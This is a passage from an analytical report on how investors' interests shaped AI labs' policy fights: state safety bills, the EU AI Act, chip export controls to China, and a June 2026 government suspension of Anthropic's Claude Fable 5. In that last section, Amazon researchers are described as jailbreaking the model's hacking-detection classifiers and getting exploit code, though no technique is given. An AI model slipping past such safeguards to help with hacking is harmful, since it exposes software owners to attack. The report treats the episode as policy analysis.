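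Google's opposition became known in early September, when The Information published *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, so both the results and a company's compliance would be uncertain, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations*. The associations made a very similar complaint about auditors in July. The problem is real, because two competent evaluators could test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions, and both would be published.

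Google's later conduct makes the objection less convincing as a complete explanation. Less than four weeks after The Information's report, Google signed the White House accord, which also calls for an outside auditor, despite the lack of standards. Google could not control the scrutiny it resisted in Massachusetts, but under the accord the companies would write the standards themselves, and nobody promised to publish the results.

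One would expect this position from Google's finances. If each evaluation cost a developer $10 million, three a year would cost Google $30 million for its Gemini models, plus about $4 million of Anthropic's bill through its 13.4% stake in the company. Both sums are trivial for a company of Google's size. A published finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon would do Google far more damage, as would the same finding about Claude, though to a lesser extent. On this measure, Google had no reason to join Anthropic because of its stake, and its competing models were a good reason not to.

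Amazon, which owned slightly more of Anthropic than Google did, took no public position of its own. It sells competing models, but they attract less attention than Gemini, so the evaluations posed less of a risk to it. That two investors with similar stakes acted differently suggests that a company's position depends more on its own AI business than on the size of its stake, although the July letter may well have reflected Amazon's views too.

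The outcome was still open in early December. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that six legislators from the two chambers, including Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, had been negotiating the bill since July 30. If the chambers do not pass an agreed text by January 5, 2027, the bill dies with the session. Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the rules, which were not in her original proposal, and her office is trying to attract AI companies to the state. If the AI rules are dropped during the negotiations, it will be difficult to say whether Google, OpenAI, the trade associations or the House's lack of interest was responsible.

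### Mistral, Microsoft and the European AI Act

In Europe, the best-known dispute about a business tie concerns Mistral, a French AI developer founded in 2023. The lobbying came before Mistral's tie to a large American company.

As EU governments and the European Parliament negotiated the AI Act in late 2023, Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying general-purpose models. It presented itself as a European company that strict rules would cripple just as it began to compete with American ones. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company, owned shares in it and made the same case in public. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. According to the LessWrong compilation, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, won over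 their home governments.

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful ones and some exemptions for openly released models. On February 26, 2024, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's newest model, which was not open, on its cloud.

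Members of the European Parliament who had fought for stricter rules were furious about Mistral's partnership with Microsoft. Some said that the talk of European champions had been a front for American technology companies. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied that the company remained independent and would keep releasing open models. British competition regulators decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

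The timing makes the accusation understandable, since companies do not usually arrange a partnership of this kind in a few days. If the two were already talking in November, then a company negotiating with Microsoft was making an argument to French officials about European independence. Whether the talks had begun by then is the crucial question, and answering it would take emails or testimony.

Even so, Microsoft is unlikely to have created Mistral's position. A young company with few lawyers had an obvious reason to oppose rules on its main product. OpenAI and Google had independently made almost the same argument to European officials. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI wanted models such as GPT-4 to be exempt from strict duties unless someone adapted them for a particular use, and Google wanted the law to focus on applications. Microsoft also lobbied against this part of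 the Act. Its €15 million investment bought less than 1% of Mistral and was small compared with the €385 million that the company had raised from other investors in December.

The Mistral case is more useful as evidence about access. In Paris, Mistral was only a few months old but had a former minister on its side, and it could make an argument about national independence that Microsoft, despite its money, could not credibly make for itself. A partner may therefore benefit from a lab's political standing without asking for anything, because both want the same rule. That benefit is hard to repeat, because once Microsoft had invested in Mistral, officials had reason to discount the lab's next appeal to European independence. In the American disputes, by contrast, the investors are far better connected than the lab.

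### The charge of regulatory capture

The most prominent accusation against Anthropic is that it supports safety laws to hurt its competitors. In October 2025 Jack Clark published a short essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", which argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing the company of fear-mongering and regulatory capture. Axios' *New AI battle* explains that the quarrel was largely about state laws. The White House had supported the proposed ten-year ban on such laws, while Anthropic had called the ban "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed SB 53.

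Dario Amodei answered about a week later. He pointed to Anthropic's federal contracts, its support for Trump's AI action plan, the former Trump officials it had hired and its preference for a single national standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. Most of this addresses another of Sacks' complaints, that Anthropic was positioning itself as an enemy of the administration. A company can have federal contracts and still want rules that burden its rivals. Amodei's more relevant point was that SB 53 spares smaller companies.

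Some evidence does support Sacks. Anthropic said that SB 53 would require practices it already followed and stop rivals from abandoning their safety commitments to compete (eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). That fits Salop and Scheffman's model, since Anthropic had already paid for compliance. Anthropic has also spent heavily on elections and polling to promote such rules, and its amendments to SB 1047 show that it can get a bill rewritten.

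But those amendments made SB 1047 less demanding for every developer, so raising a rival's costs seems an unlikely motive for them. Anthropic also didn't invent the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* traces part of its origin to an acquaintance of the author's who explained AI risks to a state senator.

The size thresholds are stronger evidence against the charge that Anthropic supports safety laws to entrench itself. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Illinois law also covers only the very largest developers. A company trying to entrench itself would normally oppose exemptions for smaller developers, but Anthropic supported bills that contained them.

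The costs of these rules fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. In 2025 Google and Meta each had many times Anthropic's revenue, so a fixed cost such as an annual audit took a larger share of Anthropic's revenue than of theirs. Google and Meta were still among the main opponents of the rules, which is evidence against the idea that the rules protected the biggest companies.

Rules with thresholds can still hurt smaller companies. In the earlier hypothetical example, a duty costing $20 million a year would take 4% of the revenue of a developer that had just passed $500 million, which might deter some investors. Meta raised a more serious concern about SB 1047, arguing that developers would stop releasing open models if the law might hold them responsible for everything other people did with them. Start-ups rely on open models because they are cheap. Anthropic sells access to closed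 models, so it would gain customers if open ones became scarce. This version of the charge was plausible for SB 1047, which would have held developers responsible for catastrophic harm, but it is much weaker for SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

Anthropic's stance has also strained its relations with the White House. In May 2025, while the company was lobbying members of Congress to reject the federal ban, White House officials complained about it at a meeting and criticized it for hiring people from the Biden administration, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). A company trying to capture its regulators would usually avoid angering them. Albergotti pointed out that the stance could still be a sensible gamble, because a reputation for principle helps recruit researchers and the administration would eventually leave office.

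Sacks and his allies are open to a similar accusation. Axios noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy technology circles in Silicon Valley, where many investors would profit from lighter rules. These financial interests do not prove that Sacks is wrong about Anthropic or that Anthropic, which has billions in revenue, is insincere in its warnings.

The Massachusetts proposal is the hardest of Anthropic's positions to explain as an attack on competitors. With it, Anthropic invited outsiders to publish reports on Claude's dangers every four months, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, Anthropic may have expected Claude to do better in those reports than Gemini or GPT.

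## Chip exports to China, where Nvidia and Anthropic disagree

Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic while the two were publicly arguing over chip exports to China. Anthropic wanted the US government to let fewer AI chips reach China, while Nvidia wanted to sell more there. Both companies stated their positions before and after the deal, so the dispute is a fairly clean test of whether an investment brings the positions of a partner company and a lab closer together.

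### What the controls restrict

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has limited exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The limits are meant to deny Chinese companies the computing power they need for frontier models, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

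The limits depend largely on a chip's performance, so Nvidia can design weaker chips that fall below them, as it did with the H20 for China. The H20 is still useful for running AI models at scale, as Feith told senators in June 2026 in *AI and the American Dream*. The H200 is more powerful, and the newer Blackwell chips are more powerful still.

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes part of this gap by requiring exporters to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That threshold equals about 760 H200 chips, which score roughly 15,800 each.

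The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it largely exempts sales to companies headquartered in the United States. Amazon and Microsoft can therefore keep equipping data centers in Malaysia, while a local competitor must apply for a license.

### The two companies' arguments

Anthropic's main argument is about national security. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), it called for strong controls on chips. It also described access to computing power as the main chokepoint in the race to build frontier AI, according to a news report that Times of Ahmedabad (2025) reposted.

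Anthropic also has a safety argument for limiting chip exports. In written questions published by U.S. Congress (2025), a representative recalled that Jack Clark had told a House committee in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, answered questions about biological weapons with minimal refusal in Anthropic's tests. American safety laws have little effect on developers in China. If those developers have fewer chips, their most dangerous models should arrive later, which gives other countries time to prepare.

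Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls give up a large market without achieving much. He says they could help Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, build a protected market at home (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). In December 2025 he told reporters that the controls had not slowed China's progress, Jones reported.

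In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). The release fits Huang's claim that export controls don't work, but it also fits Anthropic's claim that the controls have too many loopholes and that Chinese labs copy American models by training on their answers. It doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how good Kimi K3 would have been if Moonshot could have bought chips freely.

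Huang's hope of keeping China on American technology also depends on Beijing, which has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on the United States. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies wanted the chips despite the restrictions and had obtained about 10,000 each.

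Both companies also have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, while Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models.

### The quarrel in 2025

In March 2025, Anthropic asked the Trump administration to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which export controls did not yet cover. It also wanted other countries to sign agreements against smuggling before they could host data centers with more than 50,000 American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

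The companies clashed openly a few weeks later over the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten it. Its post mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in false baby bumps and shipped processors alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales".

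In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia got what it wanted, but other companies and allied governments had also protested, so it is unclear how much Nvidia influenced the decision.

### Who supported the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Republican Senator Jim Banks led the effort to put it in the annual defense bill. The act's stated purpose was to ensure that American buyers "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants", as quoted in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* by the think tank CSIS. CSIS objected that the act would cover even chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

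Anthropic supported the bill, as did Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported Amazon's support on November 13, 2025, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. Microsoft had backed the bill publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud business told Senate staffers privately that they supported it, according to The American Bazaar.

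| Company | Main interest in the bill | Stake in Anthropic at the time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | None | Against |
| Microsoft | Buys chips | None | For, publicly |
| Amazon | Buys chips and designs its own | Yes | For, privately |
| Google | Buys chips and designs its own | Yes | No comment |
| Meta | Buys chips | None | No comment |

The silence of Meta and Google comes from The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*.

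Amazon's and Microsoft's interest in buying chips explains their support for the bill better than investment in Anthropic does. Microsoft supported the bill without a stake in Anthropic, while Google had a stake but did not publicly support the bill. Besides giving large cloud companies priority in buying chips, the bill offered them a benefit abroad. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favored a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without a license, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). The clause would have made it easier for the cloud companies to equip their own data centers in other countries.

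Microsoft's earlier position also supports this. In March 2025, Anthropic's support for stronger controls had put it at odds with Microsoft as well as Nvidia, according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Microsoft later sided with Anthropic on a bill that would give Microsoft priority as a chip customer. Meta's silence is harder to explain, because it also buys huge numbers of chips. It may have expected to get them anyway, or decided to let Amazon and Microsoft risk annoying Nvidia, which supplies all three.

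The bill failed in December 2025, when congressional negotiators left it out of the defense package. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it with White House support, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop it since September, as Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* describes. The House version of the package had never contained a similar provision, so the bill would have been vulnerable even without Nvidia's campaign.

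Five days after the *Journal*'s report, while the bill was still pending, Nvidia and Microsoft announced that they would invest in Anthropic. Nvidia promised up to $10 billion, although Anthropic was lobbying to restrict Nvidia's exports.

### What the government decided after Huang's talks with Trump

Twice in 2025, Huang discussed chip exports with President Trump and the government then loosened the controls.

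| | Policy before | Huang's contact | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The government had blocked H20 sales in April | Discussions with Trump | It allowed H20 sales, and later agreed to take 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | The controls barred H200 sales | Talks that week with Trump and Republican lawmakers | Trump said on December 8 that he would allow H200 sales to approved customers |

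Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* links the July talks to the return of Nvidia's sales to China. Jones reported the December talks before Trump announced his decision, so hindsight did not influence that account.

The timing is one reason to think that Huang made a difference. Another is that letting Nvidia sell the H20 again contradicted the administration's stated policy. Feith told senators that the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, yet the administration allowed the sales that same month. Something outside the plan must have persuaded the president, and Huang had been lobbying for months.

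But Trump had other reasons to say yes. He had recently met Xi Jinping and wanted to protect a trade truce and raise money for the Treasury. The final arrangement put a 25% tariff on H200s passing through the United States on their way to China. Sacks had already argued for easing the controls, so Huang was helping officials who agreed with him, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict.

A remark Trump made in November 2026 supports the diplomatic explanation. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. If concern about relations with Beijing could delay action against a suspected smuggler, it could also explain a decision to allow legal sales.

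Huang's lobbying probably affected the timing and terms of the H200 decision, and may have decided it. The record doesn't show how much of the decision was due to his arguments and how much to Trump's interest in a deal with Xi, because both favored the same outcome in the same weeks.

Anthropic argued against Nvidia's position. On December 2, 2025, its head of national security policy, Chhabra, testified before a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). According to Sleepy (2026), in *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎*, a Chinese commentary hostile to Anthropic, Chhabra asked Congress to resist pressure to allow sales of chips like the H200 to China. Trump approved the sales six days after the testimony.

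Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, then pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. By the end of May 2026, BIS had approved licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but U.S. records do not confirm any deliveries (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Even with Washington's support, Nvidia still needed Beijing's.

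### How Nvidia lost ground in 2026

Senators tried again in February 2026, when Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, announced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Warren called a reworking of the GAIN AI Act. Sleepy points out that Amodei had just met Warren, and that Anthropic gave Public First $20 million two days after the announcement. A super PAC linked to Public First spent more than $260,000 to help re-elect Senator Pete Ricketts, who wanted to lock in the chip controls for 30 months.

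Sleepy treats such connections as proof of a long campaign against Nvidia by a network around Anthropic. The money and meetings show that Anthropic worked hard for the controls, but not that it created the senators' views, since Banks had led the GAIN AI Act months before the donations.

By July, lawmakers had added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the next defense bill, and in September Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften it, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The same lobbying approach had worked a year earlier.

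This time a scandal weakened Nvidia. Huang resigned on November 12 (PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026)) after scrutiny of his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Within days, BIS issued its rule on remote access, and Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS (2026)), an unusual disclosure for an agency.

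Huang was back as chief executive by December 3, when senators from both parties questioned him about smuggled chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He told them that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He had kept his access to the president while the government tightened the controls.

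On December 9, The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass three export control bills within days as part of the defense package. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other two bills cover chip tracking and foreign sales of chipmaking equipment. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the government could still license H200s case by case, so Nvidia would keep part of what it gained in 2025.

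The Business Times credits criticism of Huang with pushing lawmakers to act. The criticism probably helped, but the main bill had been in the defense package since the summer, before the scandal forced him out.

### What Nvidia's investment changed

| | Before the investment | After the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked the government to stop H20 sales, enforce the controls better and pass the GAIN AI Act | Opposed H200 sales in December 2025, January 2026 and July 2026; in December 2026 still opposed selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment |
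| Nvidia | Mocked Anthropic's smuggling stories and lobbied against the GAIN AI Act | Lobbied against the AI OVERWATCH Act; in December 2026 still defended licensed sales to China |

Neither company changed its position on selling advanced chips to China. If anything, Anthropic's language became harsher. In an interview two months after the deal, Amodei called the H200 decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). In April 2026, Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

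Nvidia has changed its tone on smuggling. It dismissed Anthropic's stories in 2025, but its chief executive has since told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." Nvidia has also created a board committee to oversee export controls. Both changes came a year after the investment but within weeks of the scandal, so the scandal is a much better explanation for them.

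Nvidia has a financial reason to oppose tighter export controls. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If 60% of that was profit, a year of sales at that rate would bring in about $5.8 billion in profit. Nvidia bought $10 billion in Anthropic shares at the listing, and tighter controls would have to raise their value by 58% to make up for a year's lost profit. If earlier purchases had tripled the stake, its value would still have to rise by 19%. AMD also lobbied against the controls, which suggests that selling chips is reason enough to oppose them.

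The result matches the prediction that a chip seller will oppose export controls even when its lab supports them. Anthropic did not move towards Nvidia's position either, even though it needs Nvidia's chips, so the pattern Bertrand and colleagues found in political donations did not appear here. A lab may find it much harder to abandon a position its chief executive has publicly argued for than to change which politicians it donates to.

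Anthropic's year of attacks did not stop Nvidia from buying shares at the listing either. Nvidia can profit from Anthropic's growth, and from selling the chips that growth requires, without agreeing with the lab about China.

Nvidia's stake in Anthropic might have had more effect if it had been larger, or if the issue had mattered less to Nvidia's sales. The two companies may also have held back in private, for example by not asking allies in Congress for even tougher or looser terms. Neither their public statements nor a comparison of only one investor and one lab can rule that out.

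## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Amazon's warning in June 2026 concerned a single Anthropic product, Claude Fable 5, whereas Nvidia opposed Anthropic over rules for a whole industry. The people who described the warning to reporters disagree about much of it, but none said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had asked for a restriction.

### From the release to the shutdown

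Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organizations for defending software (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking.

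Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards. The timeline is based on that post, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and reporting by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| By Thursday, June 11 | Amazon's researchers bypass a safeguard, and Amazon tells Anthropic | Herrera and Nolan |
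| Thursday, June 11 | Jassy raises the finding with White House officials, then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Herrera and Nolan |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | Amazon shares its report with officials, and at least five other companies call them | Axios |
| Early Friday, June 12 | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the new model | Axios, from an official |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, from an Anthropic source |
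| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order | Anthropic |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |

Two people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan the fullest account of Thursday. Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could threaten the financial system. Jassy called him the same day.

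The number of other callers is uncertain because GeekWire's summary of Axios' reporting includes Amazon among the five. Reuters' source said only that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who raised concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). None of these reports names the others. If the other callers had no stake in Anthropic and raised the same worry, Amazon's investment would explain little about its call.

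### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, but it took effect immediately, leaving no time to set up nationality checks.

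Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign users inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic said the model had been released to hundreds of millions of people. A nationality check that was wrong about one user in a thousand would have produced 100,000 possible violations for every 100 million users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers to consider whether they need such checks.

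The government did not publish the order or its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular buyers in China, but it had never before applied one to every foreign national.

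Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Congress did not design these powers for models that the public uses over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

### What Amodei refused

David Sacks gave the administration's version on X the next day, writing that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Sacks said the administration had offered Amodei a choice between fixing the flaw and withdrawing the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking who similarly said that Anthropic's initial position was to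 do nothing. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

Anthropic clearly did not take the models down when officials first asked, but it is less clear whether it also refused to repair the safeguard. Its eventual repair involved training a new classifier, which it announced 18 days later, so it could hardly have met a 90-minute deadline that way. Amodei may have offered to work on a repair while keeping the model online, which Anthropic could honestly describe as cooperation and the White House as a refusal.

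The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico of "begging them for hours to work with us". Nearly three hours passed between the end of the 90 minutes and the letter's arrival, so some of those appeals could have been made then. That doesn't explain why an official told Axios that the talks began early on Friday. Call logs would settle the point, since many people took part. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which draws largely on Politico, lists Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, the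 export control chief who had pressed staff to speed up Nvidia's licenses.

Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5. Another source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected.

### How serious the flaw was

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known. In its June 30 post, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which makes the finding somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested. But Anthropic also reported that all eight other models it tried on the same task, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration.

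Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". According to GeekWire, GreyNoise Intelligence founder Andrew Morris told the *Wall Street Journal* that Fable 5 had found bugs in at least four programs but that the information was far from dangerous. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

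According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that it was hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon. His argument depends more on what the model could do than on what Amazon's researchers got it to do. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public, so officials had some reason to fear that one small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. But the public evidence favors Anthropic on this point. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and the administration's public case rested on Amazon's narrower finding.

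### Earlier worries about foreign access

The administration was already uneasy about who could use Mythos. Anthropic had proposed adding 111 organizations to Project Glasswing, its program for sharing the model with organizations that protect important software, and officials approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that about 50 other organizations had also received access, and it took several days to name them, according to a *Washington Post* account summarized in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

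One of the additions was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. *Wired* identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecom firm without any such threat.

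According to Herrera and Nolan, the *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the agency was itself using the latest version of Mythos and that the order disrupted that work.

Gizmodo pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chairman, owns the *Post*. The *Post*'s account makes Amazon look less responsible for the order because it traces the order to events before Jassy's calls. But the White House confirmed the earlier threat to another outlet, so the account's main point does not depend on the *Post*.

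The claim about China is vaguer. Albergotti's single source said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The source did not identify the group, which may have been the telecom company, or explain how it gained access. Nolan, summarizing Albergotti's story, wrote that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found, but the story doesn't make that connection. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

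The order's wording fits a concern about foreign access better than one about the jailbreak, because American criminals could use the jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to vetted users. But Commerce may have chosen export controls because it could impose them within hours. When it began relaxing the controls, it cleared Mythos 5 for selected organizations first and kept Fable 5 restricted, which would make sense if the public model's safeguards were still the main concern.

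Amazon's report probably determined when the government acted. Officials who were already considering controls felt they now had "proof" of a danger, according to the Politico article that Bracy quotes. Without Jassy's calls, they might have waited for a firmer reason or acted after a call from another company.

### Criticism of the order

Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken useful tools from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

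Some supporters of export controls also criticized the order. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that it "was not well thought-out" because it stopped even Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from doing their work. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries depended too heavily on American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic or were being extremely hawkish on security.

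Administration officials defended the controls as a last resort and said that Anthropic had not taken the risk seriously. Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of the safety it had always preached. He denied that the controls were linked to the dispute over military use of Claude.

Commerce's order is hard to reconcile with the administration's own policy. On June 2, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to some frontier models before release. Sacks had made sure the executive order avoided licensing, which he considered a route to regulatory capture. But on June 12, Commerce required one company to get a license. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent legal process for doing so.

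Other developers had to take the order into account. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos' level or above would have to go through the administration before release. OpenAI said on June 26 that, after talking with officials, it would at first limit access to three new GPT-5.6 models, Nextgov reported. Jim Reid, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, warned that lasting restrictions would be bad for American technology companies generally, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). Such restrictions would also have hurt Amazon's stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

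### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16, but within two days Politico reported that a deal was in the works. On June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Nextgov reported that this group included around 100 organizations.

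Lutnick removed the remaining controls on June 30. He wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that exporting Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 no longer required a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

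The controls ended after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published its side of the arrangement:

- A new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.
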